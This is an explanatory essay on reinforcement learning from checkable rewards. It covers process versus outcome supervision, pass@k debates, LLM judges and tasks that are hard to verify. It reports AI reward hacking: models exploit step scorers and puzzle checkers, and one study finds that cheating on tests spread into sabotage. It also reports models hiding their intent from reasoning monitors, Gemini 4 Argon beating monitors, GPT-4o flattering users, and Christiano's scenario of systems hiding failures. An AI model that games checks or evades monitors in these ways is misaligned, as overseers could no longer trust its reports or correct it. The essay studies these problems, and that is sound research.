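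The argument starts from the claim that outcome rewards favor whatever scores well, including methods nobody understands. The score is also only a substitute for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work. But some measurements are very hard to tamper with. If several independent proof-checking kernels accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it doesn't matter how strange the method was. Stuhlmüller and Byun are more concerned with tasks like government policy and forecasts over decades, where the real results arrive too late to train on. Developers would have to reward a quicker substitute, which a model could game.

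The second premise is that approving steps in advance removes the incentive to game the result. If a supervisor rewards a sales pitch for accuracy before any customer sees it, the model gains nothing from the extra sales that a false claim about a waterproof phone case would bring. But a model can also game approval by learning to write steps that merely look sensible, and steps that are harmless one at a time could add up to a harmful plan. The reply is that a short step with a known purpose leaves less room for deception than a long plan, and that the supervisor can use AI tools to examine it. This works only as long as the supervisor can understand the model's work.

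The third premise is that long tasks can be divided into steps that people can judge, without making the system much less capable. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that the history of machine learning counts against this, since vision and language systems built from separate, understandable parts were overtaken by networks trained end to end. One reader of the post objected that companies would always face pressure to train for the final result. Another replied that a system trained only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which its operators would want to avoid. Stuhlmüller and Byun think it would probably be enough if most systems were largely process-based, with a little training on outcomes, by the time AI is powerful enough to transform society. In 2022 they thought it was still undecided which approach would prevail. The spread of RLVR since then has favored outcomes, at least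 in mathematics and code.

### Early comparisons

The early experiments used mathematics, where a step is usually a line or two of working. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Both gave about the same share of right answers, but they differed in how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound. In the team's best system, 3.4% of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier results.

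*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage. People labeled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and the researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step. They then used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained only on final answers.

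But Lightman and colleagues used the step scorer only to choose among finished solutions. The model that wrote those solutions was not trained on the scores, so it could not learn the scorer's weaknesses.

### Learned step scorers as rewards

To use step scores as a reward, a developer has to combine them into one number, usually the product of the scores, the lowest score or the last one. The product and the lowest score both reward a model for writing little. Ten steps that score 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60, while a single harmless sentence might score 0.99. The lowest score has a similar effect because adding a step can lower it but never raise it.

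Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems, using only a step scorer's output as the reward. One scorer, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes.

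The other scorer, from Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. That makes it less process-based than it looks, since it favors steps that tend to work, not steps that a person has approved. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3% to 4%. To find out what had earned the reward, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics:

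| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that part came from style. The other 57% remained, but accuracy was so low that it probably didn't come from sound mathematics either. These problems are very hard for such a small model, so it might not have improved much even with an accurate reward.

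Testing a scorer before training may not reveal these weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The search raised the Skywork scorer's average from 0.24 to 0.95 but failed against the Qwen scorer, which later gave the maximum score to an empty sentence.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, compared training on final answers with training on the product of the step scores. They also tried a combination, in which the answer checker sets the reward unless every attempt in a group fails. Only then do the step scores count, and each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The table shows accuracy after training:

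| Model size | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Final answer | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Combination | 72.1% | 41.6% |
| 7 billion | Final answer | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| 7 billion | Product of step scores | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| 7 billion | Combination | 92.3% | 62.3% |

Using step scores as the whole reward severely harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one. On hard problems, the smaller model's solutions averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training, but only 0.03 from a second scorer that was not used in training.

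The combination avoided the collapse, but its gains on these two tests were small. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, with this combination, a model gains nothing from a trick that shifts or scales every score for a question equally. The proof does not cover tricks that only some attempts use.

Step rewards are safer when an exact checker can judge the steps, as in the Dafny experiments by Ma and colleagues. Even there, the researchers had to penalize models for inserting unproved assumptions.

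### Right answers by the wrong route

A better outcome check can also catch a bad method. Crossing out a shared digit gives the right answer for only four nontrivial fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators, so testing a few more problems would show that the method is wrong.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles that ask for a rule explaining which trains go east. Some trained models listed the trains' labels instead of finding a rule. In a simple case, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. The checker also accepts an answer that just states that train 0 goes east, because it tests only whether the answer gives each listed train the right direction.

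To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name anymore. These are the results on the 250 hardest tasks:

| Model | Found a rule that survived renaming | Passed only by using the names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% |
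| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |

Some answers were harder to spot than a plain list. In one, GPT-5 wrote an answer formatted as a rule, but its condition listed individual cars by name. GPT-5 mini never used this kind of shortcut at its lowest reasoning effort, but used it more than 80 times across the benchmark at its highest.

Helff and colleagues found no such shortcuts in models that they believe had no RLVR training. That comparison is weak, because OpenAI does not disclose all its training methods and two of the three open Olmo models with RLVR training took no shortcuts either. Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed everything first. The copy trained with the original checker began to exploit the names about halfway through the 500 training steps, while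 the other copy did not exploit them.

The stricter checker did not use the model's reasoning, so process-based training is not the only remedy for bad methods. But the designer has to think of the right extra test. Renaming, for example, would not catch a rule about the wrong feature that happens to fit all the listed trains.

### Penalties on written reasoning

If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't reward a model for making its written reasoning look good. The reasoning can be messy, like R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese, but it can also reveal what the model intends to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to subvert a task often wrote that they would, in phrases like "Let's hack." A second model reading the reasoning could flag these attempts.

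Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to take the shortcut silently. Suppose that honest work passes a task 20% of the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass gets a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts 1 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. The average reward is then 0.2 for honest work, 0 for a shortcut that the model mentions, and 1 for a shortcut that it doesn't mention. If a few attempts already take the shortcut silently, training will make such attempts more common.

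OpenAI found that penalizing these thoughts did not stop most of the misbehavior, and that it taught models to hide their intent. It recommends against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. If a company needs a cleaner version of the reasoning to show users, a separate model can summarize or edit it.

Google follows a similar policy with its model Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Taiwanese news report *Google 將推出目前最強大的 Gemini 4 Argon 也搭配最強監控防止失控* from 聯合新聞網, monitors watch the training and alert an incident team when something looks wrong, but Google avoids training the model on their findings so that it doesn't learn to change its reasoning to evade the monitors.

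This policy conflicts with how researchers have used process-based training in mathematics, because a step scorer rewards the same text that a monitor reads. The conflict is smaller for the kind of system that Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed. If one part searches for papers and another summarizes them, the second part has to work with what the first found, so the supervisor inspects a step that the system uses. A single network, by contrast, can write down one line of reasoning and reach its answer in another way.

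*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found examples of this in ordinary use. When models were asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes said yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of this after-the-fact justification was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning turned on. On hard mathematics problems, some models used subtly illogical steps to make a guess look like a proof. A supervisor who approved those steps would be rewarding the model for making its answer look proven.

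Reasoning is harder to fake when the model needs it to solve the task. Citing Google's safety report, thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon's reasoning is readable by default and that the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result.

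## Whether this training adds ability, and whether it transfers

A model that scores higher after training on checked outcomes may only have become more reliable. If it solved a problem on 5% of attempts before training and solves it on 60% now, it could already solve the problem. A higher average score on the trained task does not establish the stronger claim that training lets a model solve problems it would practically never have solved before. It also does not establish that the model improves at work no checker scored, which is the fourth premise of the ground-truth argument.

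### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell reliability from reach, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that is right 5% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%.

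Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* of those attempts that include at least one correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Using 1/4 as *p* in the formula would give 44%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

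Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at problem A but makes it give up the approach that sometimes solved problem B:

| Model | Solves A | Solves B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

### Do untrained models catch up?

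Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. In mathematics, code and problems with images, the trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

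Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. The base model could also solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. These samples are small, but the coding results showed the same pattern, and a program is much less likely to pass a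 whole set of tests by luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the version that DAPO's developers trained from it. The base model caught up again when only answers counted. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The base model could not have memorized the 2025 problems, because they came out after its training data ended. But training brought no improvement on Minerva.

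Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They had it check each solution several times, and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. The judge may still have favored the trained model's style, as the Skywork step scorer favored another model's.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. The answer key acts as an imperfect check on the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time, the difference, *J*, is 0.7, and GRPO favors sound reasoning on average. They acknowledge that this fails when a flawed method happens to give right answers. Their argument shows only that sound reasoning becomes more common, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

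No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model can't find a solution. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 90% chance of failing 1,024 attempts in a row.

### Longer training and outside help

Some researchers think the early training runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that models trained for longer found strategies their base models did not reach even with extensive sampling. But after thousands of steps the improvement shrank, then stopped or began to reverse, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

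More training steps cannot help with a problem the model never solves, because GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by adding a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or could not solve at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, the model learned to imitate them, and reinforcement learning followed.

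Across five starting models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Training on the checked reward seems to help a model build on a new method once it has seen it. But the teacher supplied the new methods, so the result does not show that the models would have found them with the reward alone.

### What changes in the text

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual tokens that account for the improvement. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever the base model's preferred next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

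Making the base model start with "Alright," the trained model's usual first word, produced 35% of the full gain from training. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Training appears to have taught the model when to stop and check, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

A separate run with more attempts gave these results:

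| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base with the trained model's choices at 4% of tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture beats the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The mixture may do better than the trained model because its attempts are more varied. In 16 attempts at a problem, the trained model used about 3 different openings, the mixture about 10 and the base model nearly 16. A trained model's pass@256 may understate what it has learned because its attempts are so alike. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

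### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. A random reward has a *J* of 0, so it should not favor right answers. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, which they say strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit, writing code as part of its reasoning without running it, rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Code writing can't be the whole explanation, because *Mirage or Method?* found that unreliable rewards also helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle, even though that model almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping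 under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

Others suspect the model had memorized MATH-500, since it could complete many of the test's problems from truncated versions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement. With correct rewards, the model also exceeded its Max@16, a benchmark based on 16 attempts, which is some evidence that training can do more than repeated sampling. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025 as well.

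Memorized test questions do not explain every case either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems using OLMo 2. They compared two published versions of the model, one saved at the end of the main pre-training and the other after a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They trained each version 16 times on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

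In the run with the largest gain, training on the earlier version's attempts took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain over the 16 runs. The other 15 gained an average of only about 0.4 points.

Mao and colleagues also found two saved versions that both scored 3.5%, but after training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Pre-training can evidently leave a model with skills that don't show in its score until it gets a little more training.

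Random rewards are therefore a useful control. They carry no information about which answers are right, so if they raise a score almost as much as correct rewards do, most of the improvement did not come from the checker's verdicts. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised this Qwen model's score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

### Proofs of open problems

AI systems are not limited to solutions that people have already published. In 2026, Alpöge and Claude found the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

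Yue and colleagues proposed a different ceiling, which is the range of solutions a base model could produce given enough attempts. A language model assigns nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so a base model could in principle write any proof, and the practical test is whether it would do so in a realistic number of attempts.

On long tasks, making existing steps more reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 decisions in a row, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate per decision to 99.9%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Training has then put the whole proof within the model's reach, even though each step was already easy for the base model. Real systems can correct their mistakes, so the numbers are only illustrative.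 Still, tests on competition problems with a few pages of working could easily miss this effect.

The proofs do not show how much of the ability came from training on checked outcomes. The developers have not published how they trained these systems, and pre-training, imitation of good solutions and reinforcement learning could all have contributed. Alpöge also guided the work, and Lean can report errors while a proof is still in progress. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, someone would have to test the model as it was before that stage, with the same tools, guidance and computing time.

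### Transfer to other tasks

In his post on verifiability, Karpathy predicts that AI will advance fastest on tasks a computer can check, perhaps passing the best human experts, while creative work and tasks that need context and common sense lag behind. How far they lag depends on how much training on checkable tasks also improves performance on them.

Some of the ability gained from training on one checkable task transfers to others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained each model on one of four subjects (mathematics, code, database queries or general questions), then tested it on the other three. The trained models improved on the base model in nine of the 12 combinations. Training on mathematics improved results in every other subject, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, on general questions. Training on database queries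 made mathematics results 4 points worse. These figures compare statistical lower bounds on accuracy, not the accuracy itself.

Reported transfer can also come from a change in how the model writes its answers. Mathematics training usually teaches a model to put its final answer in a box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model ends with a boxed B. Both are right, but software that checks only the box counts the base model's answer as wrong.

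Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. The test questions were multiple choice, on subjects outside the mathematics training. For four pairs of base and trained models with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain was due to format. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%. In a pair with 32 billion parameters, trained by a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported lower scores for the base models than official or standardized evaluations had, which makes the improvement from training look larger.

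Transfer to open-ended writing seems weaker still. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training questions and the type of reward separately. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. But on open-ended tasks, the gains from a checker leveled off whatever questions the model trained on, and further improvement required a reward model. The experiments used small models and single replies, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

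A model can carry over bad habits too, as when the model in Anthropic's study went from cheating on tests to sabotage.

### Uneven ability

Current models still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. The questions come in families of four related versions, and when models had to be consistently right within a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

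Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their results don't measure the error rate in everyday use. But someone who relies on a model for hundreds of small steps needs consistency. Pass@k hides inconsistency because it requires only one success.

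These failures don't fully match Karpathy's prediction. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a question about the number of mugs has an exact answer that a computer can check. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise found consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 short-answer questions about images, which its developers had screened to be unambiguous and easy for people.

Developers may have trained less on such tasks than on mathematics and code. But more practice might not help much, since Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved answers about pictures far less than answers about text. If a model misreads a picture in the same way on every attempt, GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

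## Tasks without an automatic check

A question about the number of mugs in a picture at least has an answer that a computer can compare with a key. Much of the work people want from AI, such as advising a government or writing a good essay, has no key. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that this difference largely decides what AI learns to do. According to his "verifier's law," the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

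- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

The second and third are close to Karpathy's conditions for practice. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because weak tests and misleading sales figures fail it.

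Wei's prediction works better as a rule of thumb than as a law. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has since solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Past benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they can't show how much worse AI does on such tasks. The prediction is also hard to refute, since anyone can call an unsolved task impossible.

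### Whether checking is easier than doing

The law matters most if checking is usually easier than doing, which is true of only some of Wei's examples. Anyone can check a finished sudoku quickly, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus describes the same problem in science, where AI can produce a full paper in minutes but a reviewer needs hours to read it.

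John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth points out that this belief covers only problems that are already easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

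Several readers replied that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. The customer can reject anything that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof along with the program. In another example from the discussion, someone multiplies two primes with hundreds of digits each. Nobody else can easily confirm that the product has exactly two prime factors, but the check is quick if that person also supplies the two primes as proof.

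Lean's kernel checks a supplied proof and never has to decide whether a theorem is true, so a true statement without a proof earns no reward. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize the same idea for facts about programs, where finding a fact is harder than checking a proposed one.

Checking gets much harder when the work may be built to deceive. The checker has to be right about everything the author might submit, because the author needs only one flaw to get through. One participant in the discussion argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Another replied that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. This commenter found that laypeople could recognize the tricks in a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behavior fairly quickly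 when shown where to look. An AI could therefore search for flaws and leave people to confirm them. But a third participant noted that fixing one confirmed flaw after another never shows that none are left.

Reinforcement learning can find a checker's blind spots much as a deceiver would, even if the model doesn't intend any deception.

### Four reasons a task resists checking

Some outcomes come too late to be practical training signals. Suppose a city wants a program for eight-year-olds that raises the share who finish high school. School records will show whether it worked, but only after ten years. A developer could instead reward proposals for raising reading scores after one year. If the two results follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 proposals by reading score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on reading and 1.25 on graduation. That gain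 is useful, but the correlation comes from programs that nobody had optimized for reading scores. A model trained on those scores may find methods, such as drilling for the test, that do nothing for graduation.

Other outcomes happen only once. A retailer that expands abroad may know within a year whether the expansion made money, but it can't observe what it would have earned by staying home. Suppose the better strategy succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 50%, and the company is equally likely to have picked either. A success raises the chance that it picked the better one from 50% to about 55%, or 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5). Telling the strategies apart reliably would take about 385 similar companies for each strategy, and real companies differ too much to count as repeats of one experiment.

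Essays are hard to score automatically because readers want different things. Software can check the quotations in an essay on banning cars from a city center, but not whether the essay is good. Collecting more ratings may not help, because the majority may have no favorite to reward even when each reader is consistent. For example, if three readers rank three essays A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

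A drug has a definite effect, and researchers can repeat a trial, but they may not be able to afford it. A trial needs about 6,700 patients in each of two groups to detect a fall in the five-year risk of a heart attack from 5% to 4%. DeepSeek compared 16 attempts per question. Scoring 16 candidate drugs would take more than 100,000 patients and five years. Many of the patients would be taking drugs that don't work or do harm.

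The remedies differ too. Faster measurement could help with the school program, and cheaper experiments could help with the drug, but a developer would still have to decide which readers an essay should please.

### What happens to goals nobody can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that AI could make society pursue measurable goals at the expense of everything else. For example, you can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many kinds of persuasion and seeing which work, but you can't learn this way how to help him figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether you helped.

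Institutions already favor goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can try far more strategies. People will use measurable stand-ins, such as profit for value to customers or the number of complaints for public safety. At first they will notice when a stand-in goes wrong and correct it. As the systems become more complex, though, people will need trial and error to make the corrections too, and will again have to judge success by something measurable. For example, complaints could fall because the system hides its failures and discourages people from complaining. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

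The objection that people usually notice bad results is weaker when a system acts on its own and does harm slowly, because people have less chance to step in. When George Dantzig, who invented a standard method of optimization, had an early IBM computer plan his diet, its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He could read the menu before eating anything, and after several more attempts he gave up on the computer's diets. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was also easy to see, and the company began withdrawing the update within three days.

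Richard Ngo (2021), in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, objects that models may carry over what they learn to tasks with long delays. People given a new job and spoken instructions quickly pick up sophisticated concepts, including ones that are hard to measure. This objection is serious because the argument depends on poor transfer. A model could still learn to plan for results ten years away without learning to pursue results that nobody ever measures. In the discussion of Ngo's post, Christiano said he was agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measured goals or other values they had picked up in training.

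A third dispute is about whether society could change course. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists five things that could prevent it: competition, lobbying by those who benefit, real uncertainty about whether things are going badly, dependence on the systems, and resistance by the systems themselves. For example, a police chief who drops a biased prediction program may see reported crime rise and lose the job. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that people might reasonably prefer a biased program to biased officers if it also reduced crime and costs. He thought dependence and resistance were more likely to keep society from changing course.

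The experiments on sales pitches and coding tests support the early part of Christiano's argument, that training on a measure can favor work that only looks good. They don't test the later part, in which people lose the ability to correct the measure.

### Stored answers

An expert can make a hard question checkable by answering it in advance. But as the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out, the stored answer is available only in training. A tax adviser could answer 1,000 cases for a model to practice on, but a user with a new case would have no stored answer to compare with the model's. Without a stored answer, checking an answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem. Stored answers therefore help only if what the model learns transfers to new cases.

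A right answer is also hard for a rule to recognize when its wording differs from the stored answer. One method replaces the checker with the probability the model assigns to the stored answer after writing its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, such a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a checking model and 61% for a rule. But it still scores correct paraphrases too low.

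### Language models as judges

A language model can judge almost any kind of work, but Zhao and colleagues found that answers with no content can fool some of these judges. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, Llama 3 70B accepted a single colon as an answer 77.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Claude 4.

Training can partly fix this fault. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences that contained no solution, labeled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture never accepted the colon as an answer to those questions, and its verdicts on real answers still agreed closely with people's. However, Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which researchers searched again and found tokens that made repaired judges accept wrong answers between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

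Wrong answers are harder for a judge to detect when they are well written. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), models judged solutions without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model often contradicted itself, while the stronger one tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Suppose a fifth of the solutions are wrong and the judge accepts every right one. If it rejects 68% of the wrong solutions, 7% of those it accepts are wrong. If it rejects only 17%, the share is 17%, close to the 20% that would result from accepting everything.

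Zhou and colleagues compared two finished models rather than tracking one model through training, so their results don't show how quickly a judge would become less useful during a run. But the comparison suggests that using the same judge throughout is risky. Switching to a stronger judge may not be enough, since GPT-4o was little more useful than a 7-billion-parameter judge when the solutions came from strong models.

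Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is:

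*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

On the first of three question sets, the correlation between judges, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges' votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

| Question set | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
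|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli chose to include questions that divide people. But the judges agreed with one another far more than their individual accuracy would explain, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent.

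### Checklists

A checklist replaces one vague question with several narrower ones. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that people will attach checklists to documents, with marks from Claude, Gemini and GPT for accuracy, consistency, originality and readability. If these models' errors were as correlated as those on MNLI, three ticks for the same criterion would count as about 1.7 independent votes, though a reader might take them for three.

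A judge that grades answers against a list of criteria can misapply one, or the list can leave out something important, which a better judge can't fix. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and 19.8% of unmet scientific ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. As training on the medical criteria went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%, a trend that did not appear with a strong judge. Even so, when other judges compared the answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

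In another study in the survey, training with a checklist judge produced better models than training with specialized reward models, even though the judge was less accurate on a standard benchmark.

### A model's own majority vote

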